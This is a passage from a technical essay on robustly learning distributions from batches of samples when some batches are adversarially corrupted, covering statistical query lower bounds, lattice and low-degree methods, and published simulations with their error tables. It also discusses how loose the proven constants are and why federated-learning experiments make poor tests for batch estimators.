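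The Gaussian problem also seems harder when the adversary can do more than add points. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates an unknown mean with error of order β, and the 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues explains that this holds when the adversary can only add points. The 2026 theorem leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach error of order β/√n when corrupted batches are only added. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm does not show that this is possible, because its cutoff ignores added batches at a distance of order √(log(1/β)/n).

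If the theorem does mark the limit of polynomial time, it has a consequence for privacy. Under pure differential privacy with parameter ε, replacing k/ε people's batches changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^k. A private estimator that fails with probability well below e^(−k) must therefore still work when a share k/(mε) of the batches is corrupted. Kamath and colleagues substitute this share for β and solve for m. The result is that a private polynomial-time estimator with error r and such a low failure probability would need on the order of

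k√log(1/(r√n))/(r√n·ε)

batches when r√n is small. The privacy term in their own algorithm's requirement has this form, including the square root of the logarithm.

### Algorithms outside the model

A statistical query lower bound proves hardness only for statistical query algorithms. It is only evidence of hardness for other algorithms, and some polynomial-time algorithms fall outside the model. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) noted in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* that current techniques appeared unable to derive hardness for random data of this kind from standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

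Learning a parity is the classic example of a problem that is hard for statistical query algorithms but that another fast algorithm can solve. Each sample is a string of random bits with a label that records whether the number of ones in some hidden set of positions is odd. Almost every average is the same for every hidden set, so statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries. But each labelled sample is also a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly. If a small share of the labels is wrong, the equations contradict one another and the method fails.

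Lattice methods exploit a different exact structure. Zadik and colleagues consider points in d dimensions that are Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, where each coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. An algorithm that searches for short vectors in a lattice recovers this direction from d+1 points, whereas the best earlier polynomial-time methods needed on the order of d². The lattice algorithm fails if the coordinates in the hidden direction carry even slight noise. Zadik and colleagues said that their result did not contradict existing statistical query bounds, which applied only to noisy versions. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) extended those bounds to exact, discrete coordinates, so lattice methods outperform every efficient statistical query algorithm in that setting.

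Neither method obviously applies to the batch problem. In Kamath and colleagues' hard case, every possible batch has positive probability whether the target is uniform or biased, so no batch obeys an exact equation that would reveal S. Batches from the two targets differ only in how often each count occurs.

A related method classifies a problem as hard if no low-degree polynomial in the data can tell the two cases apart. Under certain conditions, its predictions agree with those of the statistical query model. Recent counterexamples to the method show that tolerance to noise is not a reliable dividing line. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of the method, discusses how far such lower bounds should count as evidence of real hardness.

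Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, hide a small share of the points on a line through the origin and choose the distribution of the others so that the low-order moments match exactly. A simple algorithm finds the line by looking for two points that nearly line up, and it still works after moderate changes to every point. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that statistical query algorithms cannot solve this problem efficiently, because each query averages a function of one point and so cannot compare two. For the same reason, an algorithm that compares batches with each other would not be a statistical query algorithm.

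*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) constructs random graphs in which any small set of edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, much as any t samples in a corrupted batch look independent. A fast test based on the rank of a matrix can still distinguish these graphs from graphs whose edges are all independent, even after a small fixed share of the edges are redrawn at random.

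Sum-of-squares programs, including Kamath and colleagues' own algorithm, do not in general fit the statistical query model either. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on such programs for problems with a hidden direction in Gaussian data, including robust estimation of a Gaussian mean. The theorem does not cover batches of symbols.

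No polynomial-time method, algebraic or otherwise, appears to be known that achieves error below order β√(log(1/β)/n) when the adversary can overwrite batches. The factor √log(1/β) is conjectured to be unavoidable for all polynomial-time algorithms, but this has been proved only for those that access the data through averages.

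## Simulations and the lack of field data

Simulations are the only evidence of how these algorithms perform when run. Jain and Orlitsky published two sets and Chen, Li and Moitra published one, so in every test the experimenters had designed the algorithm they were testing. They draw honest batches from a known target distribution and corrupted batches from another, so they can measure each estimate's error exactly.

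All three sets of simulations use the same two baselines. An oracle estimate uses the identities of the corrupted batches to pool only the honest ones, so its only error is sampling error. A naive estimate pools all the batches, and its error is roughly β times the distance between the target and the corrupted distribution.

### Four experiments on arbitrary targets

In 2019 Jain and Orlitsky simulated their deletion algorithm, which compares observed and predicted variance. They left out Qiao and Valiant's estimator and the moment method of Chen and colleagues because both needed too much time or data to run. Each point in their four plots is the average L1 error over ten trials.

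| Varied | Fixed | Batches | Error of the deletion algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | n = 1,000, β = 0.4 | 6.25k | No significant change; close to the oracle's and far below the naive estimate's |
| n | k = 200, β = 0.4 | 50 million / n | Falls roughly as 1/√n and comes very close to the oracle's |
| β, up to 0.49 | k = 200, n = 1,000 | 80,000 honest | Close to the oracle's at low β, then grows almost linearly |
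| m | k = 200, n = 1,000, β = 0.4 | varies | Falls at first, then levels off while the oracle's keeps falling |

In the first experiment the number of batches is proportional to k, so the oracle's expected total variation error is at most 0.008 for every alphabet size. A flat line for the deletion algorithm means it also needs only a fixed number of batches per symbol.

The second experiment keeps the total number of samples at 50 million. The oracle's error therefore stays at about 0.001 whatever the batch size, and any improvement in the deletion algorithm must come from how the samples are grouped. The algorithm's error falls as the batch size n grows, matching the 1/√n in both the lower bound and the theorem.

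The last experiment separates the two sources of error most clearly. Adding batches reduces sampling error but not the unavoidable error from corruption, which is at least 0.0045 for the worst-case target distribution at these settings. Jain and Orlitsky attribute the levelling-off of the error to this lower bound.

The simulations also used different corrupted distributions, and the distance from the target mattered most. A distribution very close to the target does little harm even if the algorithm keeps every corrupted batch. One that is very far away is easy to detect, and the algorithm then does almost exactly as well as the oracle. The most damaging distance lies in between and changes with the settings, so for each setting the paper reports the worst result over several distances.

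### Targets with a known shape

Chen and colleagues tested their 2020 weighted filter on smaller problems, with 4 to 128 symbols and batches of up to 1,000 samples. The paper gives the parameter that limits the number of intervals as both 5 and 10, so a typical run had either 31 or 62 honest batches. To make the corrupted distribution, they raised the target's smallest probabilities and lowered its largest ones until the two distributions were a chosen distance apart.

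In half of the experiments, the target was arbitrary, the corrupted distribution was at distance 0.5 from it, and the error was the largest difference between the estimate and the target on any union of a few intervals. As β rose to 0.4, the filter's error stayed close to 0.013 (0.4/√1000), while the naive estimate's error grew in proportion to β. With n = 500 and a growing number of batches, the filter's error levelled off at about 0.018, again β/√n, while the oracle's error fell below that.

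The other half used random five-step histograms as targets, with a corrupted distribution 0.3 away. Here the filter had a smaller total variation error than the oracle, but Chen and colleagues fitted a histogram to the filter's output, while the oracle only counted symbols. With 128 symbols, n = 1,000 and 62 honest batches, counting alone leaves an error of about 0.02. The result shows that knowing the histogram shape can reduce the error more than knowing which batches are honest, but an oracle that also fitted a histogram would have been a harder test for the filter.

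Jain and Orlitsky's 2021 simulations, which Jain describes in his thesis, include such an oracle. The targets were both continuous, one a mixture of two normal distributions and the other a mixture of two beta distributions (a family on the interval from 0 to 1). Each run had 62 honest and 42 corrupted batches of 500 samples. The corrupted batches came from a single normal or beta distribution. After each method chose its batches, a program called SURF fitted a piecewise polynomial to the pooled samples. The table gives the total variation error, averaged over ten runs, for linear and quadratic pieces.

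| Batches given to SURF | Normal mixture, linear | Normal mixture, quadratic | Beta mixture, linear | Beta mixture, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1859 | 0.1863 | 0.1724 | 0.1730 |
| Kept by the 2020 filter | 0.0724 | 0.0719 | 0.0573 | 0.0520 |
| Kept by the 2021 filter | 0.0223 | 0.0188 | 0.0218 | 0.0190 |
| Honest only (oracle) | 0.0205 | 0.0188 | 0.0222 | 0.0202 |

The error in the first row is expected, since the single normal distribution is about 0.47 from the normal mixture, and 0.4 times 0.47 is 0.19. The 2020 filter, from *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, removes more than half of this error. Its theorem requires about 3,500 batches at these settings, even without constants and logarithms, so a poor result with 104 batches is not surprising.

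The 2021 filter matches the oracle and does slightly better on the beta mixture. Jain does not know whether this is chance, an interaction with SURF, or a benefit of removing honest batches that happen to be outliers. We can learn little from the match about how much error corruption adds when data are plentiful, because the oracle's error of 0.02 already exceeds β√(log(1/β)/n), which is 0.017 here.

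In another experiment, the target was a random distribution over 500 symbols, and the error was the largest difference between the estimated and true probabilities of any union of ℓ intervals. The corrupted distributions were random distributions, random histograms with ℓ steps, and mixtures of these with the target, and the plots show the worst case for each method. Jain and Orlitsky raised ℓ from 10 to 50 and the number of honest batches in proportion, from 62 to 312. The error stayed about the same and close to the oracle's.

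### Running times and shortcuts

All the simulations ran on laptops. The 2019 deletion algorithm took a fraction of a second. The 2020 weighted filter took roughly seven to ten minutes with 128 symbols, and Jain reports that the filter's published code needed several hours for a single run with 500 symbols. The 2021 filter took less than three minutes on average with 500 symbols.

The weighted filter was slow because each round solves a large semidefinite program. To finish in reasonable time, Chen and colleagues let the solver violate the constraints by up to about 0.01. Sometimes it returned a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which can give batches negative scores. When that happened, they stopped the run and kept the current estimate, which ended 53 of the 480 trials. They also used changes in the solver's output from round to round to decide when to stop, so they didn't have to choose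 the constant in the theorem's threshold. They judged that neither shortcut noticeably affected the results, but the proof doesn't cover either one.

### How loose the proven constants are

Jain and Orlitsky's theorem bounds the L1 error by 100β√(ln(6e/β)/n). Most of their experiments use β = 0.4 and n = 1,000, which makes the bound about 2.4. The L1 distance between two distributions is never more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings, even though the simulated algorithm nearly matches the oracle there. In total variation distance the bound is 1.2, about 150 times the oracle's error in the first experiment.

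With a tenth of the batches corrupted, the theorem guarantees an L1 error of 0.1 only when n is at least about 51,000. The next table compares the bound with the largest error that corruption can cause when we pool all the batches. Both columns are in total variation distance and leave out sampling error.

| β | Proven bound at n = 1,000 | Worst error from pooling | Batch size at which the bound beats pooling |
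|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 9,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 12,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.01 | 18,500 |

The algorithm's thresholds are just as loose. With the constants from the proofs, at β = 0.4 and n = 1,000, the algorithm deletes nothing until it finds a subset with a variance gap above 0.11. Corrupted batches drawn from a distribution at distance d from the target produce a gap of about 0.24d², so the algorithm would keep all of them unless d were above 0.68. At d = 0.6, they would shift the pooled estimate by 0.24.

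Jain and Orlitsky tuned their parameters by simulation, so the program they tested follows the steps in the proof but uses different values, and the theorem does not apply to it. They also used fewer batches than the proof requires. Its condition on the median alone needs 72 honest batches per symbol, and the first experiment had fewer than four.

The proof's constants are large because each step assumes the worst case and the slack from each step multiplies. The simulations give good results with smaller constants, which suggests that a sharper analysis could prove much more, but they don't establish which constants are safe. Tuning by simulation requires guessing the attack, and a company that tunes its thresholds against one kind of corrupted batch has no guarantee against another. On real data, the company also cannot check the result because it doesn't know the target distribution.

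### Attacks that the simulations leave out

All the simulated adversaries drew their batches independently from a fixed distribution. They did not look at the honest samples, overwrite honest batches or place their own batches just inside the algorithm's cutoff. Reporting the worst result across several distances makes the test harder, but only within this family of attacks.

The restriction matters because such batches always leave a trace. If the corrupted distribution gives a subset a mass that differs from the target's by d, the expected variance gap with many batches is

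β(1−β)d²(1 − 1/n),

which is positive for every d other than zero. An adversary who gives every corrupted batch the same count can avoid this, as in the earlier example where all of them report 0.55. Suppose n = 1,000, β = 0.4 and p(S) = 0.5, and every corrupted batch contains exactly 520 samples from S. The gap on S is then slightly below zero, but the pooled estimate still moves by 0.008, about eight times the oracle's error in the experiment on batch size. No threshold on the gap, however well tuned, would catch this attack.

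The simulations also omit the worst attacks in the proofs, such as the disguised coins and the mirror-image attack. The simulated errors therefore come from fairly simple attacks, and a determined adversary could cause larger errors.

The honest batches were also simpler than real ones because they all came from exactly the same distribution. For the arbitrary target distributions in the 2020 and 2021 papers, the experimenters drew each symbol's weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This makes most probabilities similar, whereas in real text a few words are very common and most are rare.

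### No test on real batches

I know of no published test of a variance-gap filter on real user data, though one may exist. The recent papers by Kamath and colleagues and by Ng and colleagues are theoretical, and the code for the earlier simulations generates its own data.

The nearest field with experiments on real data is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Ng and colleagues explain that the devices send summaries such as gradients, which are lists of suggested changes to the model's parameters. A filter can compute the covariance of gradients, but no formula predicts it from their mean, as q(1−q)/n does for the variance of a subset's frequency. The results for batches of symbols therefore don't carry over directly.

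*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2025) shows how different the experiments are. It uses 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not spam and 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and divides the training data among 20 clients, four of which are malicious. It compares its method with standard defences such as the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, and Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. None of the methods it names is a covariance-based filter.

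This design would also be a poor test of a batch estimator. Even with two symbols and β = 0.2, the theory requires on the order of 50 batches, and the design has only 20 clients. The clients also differ greatly. In the spam experiment, four clients hold only spam and the other 16 hold only ordinary email. If each client's labels formed a batch, the four spam clients would look exactly like a corrupted fifth of the data. The average client has 20 percent spam, so a spam-only client is 0.8 away from it, and a guarantee that allows for honest variation of that size is useless.

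A useful first test would compute the variance gap for a few sets of common words, using word counts from several thousand phone users and no corrupted batches. This would show how much real users differ. For a set with mass 0.5 and batches of 1,000 words, a standard deviation of 0.016 in the users' own rates would produce twice the predicted variance. If real users vary more than that, the filter would need a higher threshold than any of the simulations required, and corrupted batches would be harder to detect.
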